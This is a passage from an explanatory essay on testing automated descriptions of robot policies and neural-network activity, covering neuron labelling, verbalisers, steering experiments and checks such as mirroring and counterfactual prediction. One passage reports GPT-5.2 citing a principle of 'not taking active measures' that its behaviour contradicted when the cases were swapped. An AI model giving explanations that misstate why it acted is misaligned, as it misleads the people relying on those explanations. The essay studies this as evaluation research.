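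A test with people gave more direct evidence. Five participants, two of whom had co-written the paper, chose among the skills in real time to guide robots through mazes and push a cube. They succeeded in at least 84 per cent of attempts on each task, which would have been difficult if the skills had behaved unpredictably. But a skill's effect can depend on the skill used before it, and a description of one skill run alone would miss this. In a boxing game, switching from skill 5 to skill 2 made the humanoid lean back to avoid a punch, and switching from 2 to 5 made it throw a strong punch.

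## Do labels attached to a network's internal activity make better evidence?

So far, the language models have worked almost entirely from outside the policy, using states, recordings, videos or a simplified copy of the policy. But two policies can behave identically in every recorded run and still compute their actions differently. Any such difference must lie inside the networks, so it makes sense to look there.

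A network's activity is the set of numbers its units produce while it processes a state. These numbers are harder to label than those in a state vector. A designer chose the Ant's velocity along y as the fifth number in its state, but nobody assigned a meaning to the fifth unit of a hidden layer, so a label for that unit can't be checked against documentation.

### Translating an agent's plan

Some agents learn to predict the results of their actions. The Dreamer family of learning algorithms trains a world model, a network that compresses the agent's observations into an internal state and predicts the next internal state after each action. The model can run many steps ahead without the simulator by feeding its predictions back into itself, a process known in the Dreamer literature as dreaming. In *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, Barker and Leonetti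 (2026) named their method for putting the resulting plans into words Somniloquy, or sleep-talking.

The translator is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. To get training examples, Barker and Leonetti wrote a program for each simulated world, called a narrator, that reads the simulator's true states and describes what the agent did. The translator receives the agent's internal states from a stretch of experience and learns to reproduce the narrator's text for that stretch.

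In the main test, the translator described a plan of 16 steps, the agent carried it out, and the narrator described what had happened. BLEU-4, a close relative of Google-BLEU, then compared the descriptions. The scores stayed high throughout training in Crafter, the Minecraft-like game, and were lower and more variable in AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen. (The paper plots the scores without giving exact figures.)

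This comparison doesn't work when chance affects the outcome, because a correct plan may not come true. For that case, Barker and Leonetti built a grid world with teleporters that send the agent to random places. They translated 30 plans from each starting state and compared the frequency q of each outcome in the translations with its true probability p:

distance = ½ Σ |p − q|.

If a teleporter sends the agent north or east with equal probability, but it goes north in 60 per cent of the translations, the distance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Barker and Leonetti describe the match as only "somewhat" accurate.

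They also used the translations as a reward. In another grid world, they trained the world model on 50,000 random steps, froze it, and trained four policies inside it for goals such as "go to the red key". A policy received a reward of 1 at the first predicted state whose translation contained the goal. When they ran the trained policies in the simulator, all four reached their goals every time. Success depended on the agent's actual position in the simulator, so the translations must have been reliable enough about those four objects.

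When a translated plan doesn't match what happens, Barker and Leonetti can't tell whether the world model or the translator made the mistake. A match is also ambiguous, because the translator learns to reproduce what happened in the simulator, which may differ from what the internal states represent. If the world model regularly confused two objects, the translator could learn to correct the confusion, and its accurate text would hide the world model's mistake.

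The translation also forecasts the policy's actions rather than giving the reason for them. The policy chooses each action from the current internal state, and the plan comes from running that policy inside the world model. Barker and Leonetti make the same distinction, writing that their translations are about the "what" and explanations are about the "why".

### Steering an Ant from the inside

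In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) both read and changed a network's activity. Their simulated Ant walks on a floor of 16 squares, four of them coloured, and has to visit the colours in a set order. They recorded a trained Ant doing short versions of this task, then trained a second network to predict the Ant's next action and observation from the recording so far. The recordings contained no rewards or goals.

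They used a simpler grid-world version of the task to test whether such a network infers where an agent is heading. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the agent's current subgoal from the activity of one layer. The probes' accuracy rose from about 30 per cent in the early layers to about 50 per cent around the middle. Guessing among the four subgoals would give about 25 per cent. The probes' accuracies are averages that include the first steps towards each subgoal, when the agent's movements reveal little about where it is heading.

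For the Ant, the researchers trained one controller per colour. Each controller is a matrix, U, that changes the activity e in one layer at every step:

e ← e + Ue.

Kobayashi and colleagues kept the network's own weights frozen. They made the Ant complete a longer sequence of colours than any in its training, with a high success rate, by switching the controllers on in the right order.

They then removed the subgoal labels. Another network, the metacontroller, learned to generate controllers from a code of eight numbers and to decide when to change the code. Its changes lined up almost perfectly with the moments when the recorded Ant turned to a new colour. To find out what the codes did, the researchers ran the Ant with random ones, noted which were active when it reached each colour, and injected those codes in other situations:

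| Test | Success without the code | Success with the code |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the chosen colour in a new layout | 23% | 36% |
| Going straight from one colour to another, in an order absent from training | 10% | 24% |

A caption can't provide this kind of evidence. Suppose a language model writes "The Ant is heading for blue" and is right every time. If somebody changes "blue" to "red" in the caption, the Ant will still walk to blue. The caption's accuracy shows that it goes along with the Ant's behaviour, but not what produces the behaviour. When Kobayashi and colleagues injected a "go to blue" code, they changed the network's activity and the Ant reached blue more often:

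P(reaches blue | code injected) − P(reaches blue | no code) = 0.36 − 0.23 = 0.13.

This result therefore supports an explanation as well as a description.

The effect is modest, since the Ant still missed the chosen colour 64 per cent of the time. The researchers note that the codes came from other layouts and from noisy sampling. A code that made the Ant wander more might also raise its chance of reaching blue, so it would help to know how often the codes for other colours led it to blue.

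Steering also shows only that the activity *can* control where the Ant goes. The unsteered network might choose its direction in some other way. The code tracked the subgoals when the network was frozen first. When the researchers instead trained the network and the metacontroller together, the code usually changed only once, at the very start, and no longer tracked them. This suggests the frozen network already contained activity organised by subgoal, which makes that possibility less likely.

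In the grid world, the probes could decode the subgoal from activity in the middle of the network through to the end, but steering worked best in the middle. An accurate label for activity in a late layer may therefore be a poor guide to where the behaviour can be changed.

### When a language model labels neurons

Most of the evidence about automated labels comes from language models, because researchers have labelled far more parts of them than of robots' policies. In the best-known early attempt, in 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons (single units) in GPT-2 XL, an older language model.

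According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 first received five excerpts of text that strongly activated a neuron, with the activity on each token converted to a whole number from 0 to 10. It wrote a short explanation, such as "days of the week". A second run of GPT-4 then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activity on every token of some test excerpts. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

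Suppose the explanation is "the word south":

| Token | The | robot | is | going | south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Simulated activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The correlation is 0.98, although the simulation misses the weak response to "going".

More than 1,000 of OpenAI's neuron explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI also acknowledged that the explanations covered only the text that activates a neuron, not what its activity does. Two neurons that respond to full stops would get the same label even if one helped the model capitalise the next word and the other helped it count sentences.

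In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They wrote sentences containing examples of what each explanation described, and searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron. The neurons responded in 64 per cent of the cases where the explanations implied they would, and the explanations covered only 50 per cent of the cases in which the neurons responded. The "days of the week" neuron, for instance, did not respond in a sentence about Thursday but did respond in one about Philadelphia.

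Labels with these errors could still score highly because GPT-4's simulation used only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activity and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If 0.1 per cent of all excerpts contain it, the chance is about 0.5 per cent. A few recordings of an Ant will usually miss a rare fall for the same reason.

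In a second test, Huang and colleagues changed the neurons' activity. GPT-2 completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a group of neurons represents the year, copying their activity from that sentence into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001 instead of 2024. On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Only neurons labelled as responding to numbers did somewhat better than random ones.

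The test could detect an effect, because neurons the researchers chose by how closely their activity tracked the relevant words did much better, and replacing a whole layer often changed the answer. But they found no task in which a single neuron was enough. Part of the problem may be that a concept is spread over many neurons, so a label for any one of them couldn't explain the behaviour.

### A good score for a network that has learned nothing

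Later work has mostly labelled features instead of neurons. To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found and labelled features in language models with up to 7 billion weights, and in copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained ones.

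The labels for the random copies may have been correct, because those networks tended to have features that responded to only one or a few particular tokens, and such features are easy to label correctly. In the trained models, the features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, but the scores didn't reflect this difference. A label can therefore score highly because it fits its feature, even if the feature isn't part of anything the network has learned.

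An untrained Ant policy would probably have similar features. Its input includes the y coordinate, so even with random weights, some of its units would become more active as the Ant went south. The label "active in the south" could be correct for such a unit without describing anything the Ant has learned. Labelling an untrained policy in the same way would show how much of a score comes from the input alone.

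The scoring of labels can also be flawed. In a common test called fuzzing, a language model receives a label and some text with certain tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored tests of 500 GPT-2 features. Most of the genuine examples had the feature's strongest token in the centre. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the centre token was marked was 97.9 per cent accurate, compared with 83.8 per cent for the language models. The stored tests didn't record the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code, but a rule that only counted the marks did almost as well.

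Chen also found a shortcut in OpenAI's 2023 data, which lists each neuron's five most activating excerpts first. A rule that ignores the explanation and predicts activity throughout those five excerpts and none in the rest had an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4's score is therefore weak evidence that the explanations are good, though this doesn't mean that GPT-4 used the order of the excerpts.

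Chen removed the position cue by cutting the text at random points. A commercial scoring model still reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels, but only 0.013 with labels shuffled between features. The labels therefore contained information about the features, and the comparison with shuffled labels measured that information far better than the original score did.

Individual scores can also depend heavily on which text is randomly sampled. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) repeated the labelling with different random samples of text. For simulation scores on a small language model, the choice of sample accounted for 59 per cent of the variation, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7 per cent. The average score was fairly stable, but the ten best-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about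 as much as would be expected by chance. Researchers who choose the best-labelled features to study may therefore be choosing features that scored well by chance.

### Reading the activity or recovering the input?

A newer approach is to give the activity directly to a language model, called a verbaliser, and ask it questions in ordinary language. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether the answers contain "privileged" information, which can be learned only by looking inside the target model and not from its input.

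They used questions from earlier tests of verbalisers, such as naming a country's currency from the activity that the country's name produces. For comparison, they gave the same question and the original text to an ordinary copy of the model, with no activity at all. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of question:

| Model | Verbaliser trained on activity | Verbaliser without such training | Input text only |
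|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Neither verbaliser beat the text-only model overall. A verbaliser could answer these questions by recovering the word "Japan" from the activity and then supplying "yen" from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues showed this was feasible by training another model to reconstruct the input text from the activity. On about half of the question types, answers based on the reconstructed text were as accurate as the verbaliser's.

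The verbalisers may not have worked this way, but the tests couldn't rule it out. So Li and colleagues taught target models facts about made-up people that the verbalisers had no other way of knowing. The trained verbaliser identified a person's country 72 per cent of the time when it matched what the name suggested, 3 per cent when the researchers shuffled the facts between people, and 0 per cent when the names and facts were both pure fantasy.

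They also did the reverse, teaching the fantasy facts to the verbaliser but not to the target. The verbaliser gave the "correct" answer 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers could be lucky guesses, since each question had at most about ten possible answers. But 45 per cent is far above chance, so the verbaliser was evidently drawing on its own training rather than the target's activity. A language model makes much the same mistake when it explains a rescue robot's behaviour by what rescue robots normally do.

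Better-trained verbalisers have partly answered this criticism. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalisers on about a million varied examples and tested them on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word wasn't in the prompt, so a verbaliser couldn't find it just by recovering the prompt. The verbaliser named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of examining a model's internal activity. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) describe hallucination and vagueness as continuing problems, and their changes to the training improved the verbalisers' abilities only slightly.

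Natural language autoencoders check descriptions differently. One network describes the activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activity. But Šekrst and Geld argue that this doesn't make the description true, just as a serial number can identify a robot without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts an early result that supports this distinction. The descriptions matched the right activity among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying what the activity represented.

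These descriptions can still be useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to judge the period when a text was written, or its author's age or native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activity than when given the text itself. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better from the text alone. The text therefore contained the clues, and the descriptions brought out information that was present in Qwen's activity but that Qwen couldn't report when asked directly.

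Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false statements by having another model reward true ones near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

The reasons for a model's answers were harder to recover than facts. In one test, Qwen answered 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, then one in which the square marked a wrong option. If Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square and asked again, to see whether the square had caused the error. A judge then tried to work out the cause from a description of Qwen's internal activity. The judge's accuracy stopped improving early in the autoencoder's training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method clearly raised it. They also cite a 2026 study in which several methods of reading activity, including this one, were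 no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Describing a network's internal activity therefore doesn't automatically make it easier to explain why the network did something.

### Withholding the robot's activity

Researchers can run a comparison like Li and colleagues' on robots by withholding the policy's activity from the model that writes the label and checking whether the label changes. If the label stays the same, it is no evidence that the model used that activity.

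The test is most revealing with two policies that behave alike for different reasons. Suppose two Ants trained with every goal in the south. One learned to follow the goal's coordinates and the other learned always to go south, so their recordings are identical. These are some possible results:

| What the labelling model receives | Label for the Ant that follows its goal | Label for the Ant that always goes south |
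|---|---|---|
| State and recording only | "heading for the goal" | "heading for the goal" |
| Activity as well, but the model doesn't use it | "heading for the goal" | "heading for the goal" |
| Activity as well, and the model reads it correctly | "heading for the goal" | "heading south" |

In the first two rows, the label for the first Ant is correct by luck. Testing that Ant alone would not have revealed this.

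The labelling model should receive the full state in every version, including the goal's coordinates. Otherwise it might use the activity only to recover input that the researcher left out. The label might also change merely because adding the activity makes the prompt longer. To rule this out, the researcher can keep the text the same and swap the two Ants' activity. If the labels depend on the activity, they should swap too.

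For Somniloquy, the equivalent would be a translator that receives the agent's starting observation and planned actions, but none of the predicted internal states. Each training run in Crafter used a single fixed world, so those inputs might be enough to work out what would happen. If this translator scored as well as the original, the original's high scores would not show that Somniloquy had read the agent's plan.

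A label that passes these checks still needs a test like Kobayashi and colleagues'. If the model labels some of the first Ant's activity as "heading for the goal", the researcher can leave the goal in the south and replace that activity with the activity that a goal in the east produces. If the Ant then walks east, the activity helps to direct it. If it keeps walking south, the label may describe information the network contains but doesn't use to choose the Ant's direction.

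## How can a description be tested before it is trusted?

A program can check "The robot is in the southern area" against the simulator almost instantly, but testing "It walks south because the goal is there" requires an experiment. It makes sense to check the position first, then the behaviour summary, and the explanation last, because a model's account of why the Ant went somewhere is hardly worth an experiment if the model is wrong about where the Ant is.

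### Checking positions with code

For the Ant prompt of Rho and colleagues, one line of Python gives the ground truth:

`"southern" if y < 0 else "northern"`

A test program can run this line on many states and count how often the model's description differs from the result. It should compare each description with both the simulator's y and the rounded y that the model received, to separate rounding errors from misreadings.

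The choice of states matters too. An Ant that has learned to stay in the north will supply mostly northern states. Suppose that 970 of 1,000 sampled states are northern. A labeller that always answers "northern" would score 97 per cent without reading a single coordinate. Balanced accuracy exposes this by averaging the accuracy for each category:

½ × (970/970 + 0/30) = ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%,

which is no better than tossing a coin. A simulator can place the Ant anywhere, so there is no need to settle for only 30 southern states.

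A labeller that gets a perfect score on a test can still make errors on other states. If it gets 1 per cent of states wrong, the chance that it passes 300 independent checks without an error is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Zero errors in 300 checks therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only error rates above about 1 per cent. After n checks without an error, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, which gives 10 per cent for 30 southern states and 0.1 per cent for 3,000.

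The checks also have to be independent. Three hundred consecutive states from one walk are very similar, and if the program reuses stored descriptions, many of those states may share a single description.

Rho and colleagues' program stores its descriptions for the Ant, so the line of code above could check all of them without querying the model again. Nobody would have to estimate the error rate from a sample.

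When sampling is necessary, it should include extra states near y = 0, because errors of rounding and confusion about the exact boundary occur only there. The strip within half a unit of the line makes up 1 per cent of a square 100 units wide, so 300 random positions would include about three from it. But extra sampling distorts the overall error rate. If the model is wrong on 5 per cent of states in the strip and 0.1 per cent elsewhere, the true rate over the square is

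0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.15%.

Without this reweighting, a test that drew half its states from the strip would give 2.55 per cent, about 17 times too high.

### Mirroring the state and rebuilding the numbers

Another test is to negate y and ask again. If the Ant at y = −0.5 is southern, the same Ant at y = 0.5 should be northern. A model that drops minus signs will answer "northern" both times. One can also change a number that shouldn't matter, such as the height, and check whether the label stays the same.

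These tests don't need ground truth, which makes them useful for words that are hard to define in code. There may be no exact rule for "leaning left", but the mirror image of a robot that leans left should lean right. To test such words, the program has to mirror the whole body, negate the sideways velocity, yaw and roll, and swap the left and right leg joints. A labeller that always confuses left with right will still pass, so a person should also check a few labels.

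To find out what a sentence preserves, a program or a second model can try to rebuild the numbers from the sentence alone. "The robot's x, y position is 3, 7" gives back both coordinates, but "The robot is located in the southern area" gives back only the sign of y. No reader could do better. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) puts this in terms of the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If a model receives the data D only through a description T(D), its output Y can't contain more information about the data than the description does:

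I(D; Y) ≤ I(D; T(D)).

If the Ant's 10,201 whole-unit positions are equally likely, identifying one takes log₂ 10,201 ≈ 13.3 bits of information, and a choice between "northern" and "southern" provides at most one bit.

Caut, Rouillard and colleagues (2025), in *Representing data in words*, tested whether data could be rebuilt from generated descriptions of football players, countries and people who had taken a personality test. A language model read each description and tried to work out the category of every statistic behind it, such as "outstanding" for a striker's goals. The researchers repeated the test with descriptions that a model had written without the data. These still gave better results than guessing for the players and countries, probably because the model already knew something about them, but they did about as well as guessing for the anonymous test-takers.

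The same control would work for a robot. If an Ant is almost always in the north, a model given no coordinates may still write "northern", and the sign of y reconstructed from that description will usually be right. Only accuracy above that of the control is evidence that the model used the coordinates.

A description can be true even if the numbers can't be rebuilt from it. The football descriptions did worst, partly because one sentence about a forward who "has struggled to make a significant impact" could condense several statistics. Caut and colleagues concluded from their human ratings that these descriptions were more varied in wording, not less accurate.

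### Is the language model needed at all?

For a rule as simple as the Ant's, the line of code that checks the description could also have produced it without a language model, using a fixed template for the sentence.

A language model can still help by writing the rules, as ChatGPT and Claude did for Yang and colleagues. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes Python functions that detect events such as picking up a key. Each event moves a robot or game-playing agent on to its next subtask and can bring a reward. A second model critiques the code, and a person can approve or correct it. On most of the simulated robot-arm tasks, arms trained with these rewards succeeded more often than arms rewarded only for finishing. This is indirect evidence that the functions detected events correctly, since a robot can also learn from labels that are sometimes wrong.

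A generated function can also return no label, as in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026). This would be sensible for a posture halfway between standing and crouching.

Research on turning databases into text more directly compares writing a program once with querying a model every time. The input is a list of facts such as "Chopin, birthplace, Poland", and the output is a sentence. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025) had Llama 3 70B write a program of thousands of short rules. In 75 outputs checked by people, the program made fewer minor errors, such as misspelt names, than the same model writing each text directly (4 per cent of outputs against 8), but it stated unsupported facts more often (13 per cent against 7). The researchers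 suspect that some of these unsupported facts came from examples the model had made up for training.

Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, later divided the work between several copies of a model. One designs the program, one writes it, one invents test cases, one judges the outputs and one works out why any tests failed. Human annotators found no hallucinations in 100 outputs from a program that GPT-4.1 had written this way, though by the 3/n rule the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent. They found minor hallucinations in 7 per cent of the texts that Llama 3.3 wrote directly, and major ones in 5 per cent.

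That comparison involves two different models, so the program's advantage may come partly from GPT-4.1. Lango and Dušek also had Llama write programs, and used a Llama judge to count the outputs with unsupported facts:

| Data | Llama 3.3 writes each text | Program by Llama 3.3 | Program by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 4.4% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Facts with the names switched | 20.9% | 7.0% | 6.9% |

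With Llama in both roles, the program had no advantage on ordinary facts but a large one on false facts. We would expect this if the program copies whatever the data contain, while the model sometimes relies on what it learned in training. The programs' sentences were also clumsier. On the switched facts, the judge rated 52 per cent of the GPT-4.1 program's outputs as grammatical, compared with 82 per cent of Llama's.

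A program's biggest advantage may be that people can inspect it. Lango and Dušek highlighted one word in each of 25 outputs and asked two software engineers to find the line of code that had produced it. The engineers found every line, in an average of 9.6 seconds. When they repaired outputs that had left facts out, almost every repair took less than five minutes. The program also processed the whole standard test in 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while Llama took 6,360 seconds on a graphics processor. It could still fail on unfamiliar input, and some programs stopped with an error when dates came in a different format.

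If fixed templates sound too stiff, code can compute the facts and leave only the phrasing to the model. Caut and colleagues do this by converting each statistic into a z-score,

z = (value − average) / standard deviation,

and then into a word, with "outstanding" for anything above 1.5. Suppose that a group of trained Ants averages 1 metre per second with a standard deviation of 0.2. An Ant moving at 1.4 metres per second has a z-score of 2, so code could call it "very fast" before the model writes anything.

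When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own texts in this way, it found unsupported conclusions in 91 per cent of those written without data, 50 per cent of those based on raw statistics and 18 per cent of those based on the computed wording. In 121 ratings by 26 people, however, the texts based on raw statistics and those based on the computed wording did not differ significantly in faithfulness. The improvement from 50 to 18 per cent may therefore depend partly on the judge.

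*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results can depend on the model used as judge. The researchers gave nine open-weight models facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, some of them altered to be false, and asked for sentences in four languages. Kimi K3, the main judge, scored the sentences from false facts only 0.049 points lower for faithfulness than those from true facts, on a five-point scale. For the same sentences, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview's scores differed by 0.177 points. On held-out examples, DeepSeek agreed much less well with human annotators than Kimi did (0.35 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement).

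Current large models usually state a surprising fact correctly, such as a rescue robot walking away from a victim, but there are exceptions. When the data dated a 1620 battle to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620. With robots, code can catch many such changes without a judge by searching the finished sentence for the computed number or direction.

The choice of words still needs explaining to readers. *What You Prompt Is What You Get* (Caut, Zenebe and colleagues, 2026) points out that "below average" means something different among professional footballers than in the general population. It proposes publishing a "prompt card" that records the data, the exact model version, the examples in the prompt and the rules for turning numbers into words. For the Ant, a card like this could have settled the order of the four rotation numbers.

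### Testing a behaviour summary on new runs

Testing a summary such as "This skill walks north" first requires turning it into a condition that a program can check. For example, the Ant might have to finish at least 5 metres north of its starting point, without its torso dropping below 0.31 metres, in at least 90 per cent of runs. In *CORE* (2026), a language model writes Python functions that take an agent's whole trajectory and return yes or no for each key step of a task. A similar function could check each run of the Ant.

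The test runs must be new, because a model that searches a few recordings for a pattern will often find one by chance. Suppose it considers 20 unrelated patterns, each of which occurs in half of all runs. The chance that at least one of them appears in all of five recorded runs is

1 − (1 − ½⁵)²⁰ ≈ 47%.

The chance that a particular pattern of this kind then appears in all of ten new runs is only 1 in 1,024.

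Comparison with an untrained policy is as useful for testing summaries as for testing labels on a network's activity. A summary such as "It makes frequent small movements with its legs" may be true both before and after training.

With several skills, someone can shuffle the summaries between them and check the matches again. Suppose that seven of ten skills walk north and the others walk south, east and west. If the summaries name the right directions but are in random order, a northern skill will get a northern summary 70 per cent of the time, and each of the others will get its own summary 10 per cent of the time. The average accuracy is

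0.7 × 0.7 + 3 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 52%.

A labeller that scored 60 per cent on these skills would therefore be little better than one that had mixed them all up.

### Does the explanation help someone predict a change?

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example of testing an explanation on a new question. A model outputs the explanation that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to answer that starfish swim too, and if it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader.

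*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turned this idea into a measure. A predictor, itself a language model, sees another model's answer to one question and has to predict its answer to a similar one. It does this once without the model's explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

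If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30 per cent. A gain of 100 per cent means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanation made predictions worse.

The study tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions were about real records, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and the two in a pair differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Every model's explanations improved predictions on average across five predictors, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent, or about 4 to 11 percentage points in raw accuracy.

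However, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and its explanation cited a principle of "not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

These models were explaining themselves, whereas a language model that explains an Ant's behaviour is explaining a separate system. The study's closest comparison replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gains were then 28 to 33 per cent, compared with 30 to 36 per cent for the models' own explanations. So most of the benefit didn't depend on self-knowledge, which is encouraging for an outside explainer. But two language models that give the same answer to a medical question have far more in common than a language model and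 an Ant's policy.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* attributes the remaining difference to models' privileged knowledge of themselves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign of such knowledge. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own and each other's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The experiment used yes-or-no predictions instead of free explanations, so it doesn't directly refute the earlier result.

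Karvonen and colleagues also examined why descriptions of a model's internal activity had not helped a predictor. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder usually mentioned both the prompt feature that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but they stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that had an effect.

The choice of predictor also affects the result. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write explanations. The explanations were specific, confident and often wrong, so they helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. The test should therefore include at least one strong predictor.

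Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt in *From Plausible to Actionable* that tests based on altered inputs can establish faithfulness for language models. A model may answer differently when it receives the same prompt twice or when someone removes a comma, and an artificial input may contain patterns that give the answer away. Simulated robots are easier to test in some of these respects. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same state, and changing a goal's coordinates involves no rewording. But an edited state can still be artificial, for example if the Ant's torso is under the floor, and a policy's response to an impossible state may reveal little about its normal behaviour. It is safer to use states that the simulator has produced.

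Herrewijnen and colleagues are more positive about using a language model to put another method's findings into words, as long as a separate step checks the text for omitted or invented causes. This use is similar to having a language model explain a robot's behaviour.

The two Ants that learned with every goal in the south show how the measure would work. Take the one that always goes south, and suppose that the new goals lie equally often in the north, east, south and west. An observer who has seen only a southern run might guess half the time that the Ant will follow the goal and half the time that it will go south. This would be right for every southern goal and for half of the others:

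0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%.

With the explanation "It walks south because the goal is there", the observer would always predict the direction of the goal and be right only 25 per cent of the time. The gain is

(0.25 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = −100%.

The explanation "It always goes south" would score +100 per cent. But if all the new goals were in the south, the observer would be right every time with or without an explanation, and the formula would give 0 ÷ 0. The measure works only if the competing explanations predict different behaviour in the new situations.

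Most methods for this kind of question in reinforcement learning look for a similar state in which the policy would act differently. So far, researchers have applied them only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games, according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026). One such method, from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), generates earlier states from which the agent would have taken the action a user wanted. People who saw these states were significantly better at identifying what in the environment had made the agent fail.

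Some what-if answers don't explain why a policy chose an action. *TalkToAgent* (2025) can simulate what would happen if an agent took another action for a while. This may show that turning left would have earned less reward, but it doesn't show that the policy turned right for that reason.

### Changing the world and the policy

Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the model can make a change and see the result instead of predicting it. In one of their cases, Gemma-3-27B misjudged the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers changed the function's misleading input names from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. A full investigation cost one or two dollars.

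The equivalent for an Ant is to move the goal. A simulator can start both runs from the same state with the same random numbers, so that any difference between the paths comes from the move. A researcher can also leave the goal where it is and change only the coordinates the policy receives. If the Ant walks to the false coordinates, the policy is using them to choose its direction. Changing an input that the explanation treats as irrelevant by a similar amount is a useful comparison, because a policy may stumble after any unfamiliar change.

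The researcher should decide before the test what counts as an effect. Karvonen and colleagues counted a change as effective if it moved the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it moved it by 15 or less, and left out the cases in between. Smaller effects take many runs to detect. When Kobayashi and colleagues steered their Ant towards a colour, the effect was a rise from 23 to 36 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a rise, a researcher needs about 190 runs with the change and 190 without.

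Changing the network's activity, as Kobayashi and colleagues did, tests a claim about what happens inside the policy. Other tests check where the explanation came from. Disguising a familiar game can show whether the model relied on memory. Withholding the policy's activity, as Li and colleagues did with language models, can show whether the description depended on it.

| Test | Claim it supports | What it misses |
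|---|---|---|
| Compare descriptions with code | The descriptions of these states are correct | States outside the sample, and anything the sentence leaves out |
| Balance the categories and add states near the boundary | The model can tell north from south, even close to the line | Rare errors, since none in 300 checks still allows a rate of about 1% |
| Mirror the state | The label depends on the sign of y | A model that always swaps north and south |
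| Rebuild the numbers from the sentence | The sentence preserves those numbers | Other false statements in the sentence |
| Count the behaviour in new runs | The skill tends to do this | Situations that no run reached |
| Summarise an untrained policy | Training produced the behaviour | Why the trained policy behaves this way |
| Shuffle the summaries between skills | The summaries tell the skills apart | Errors that all the summaries share |
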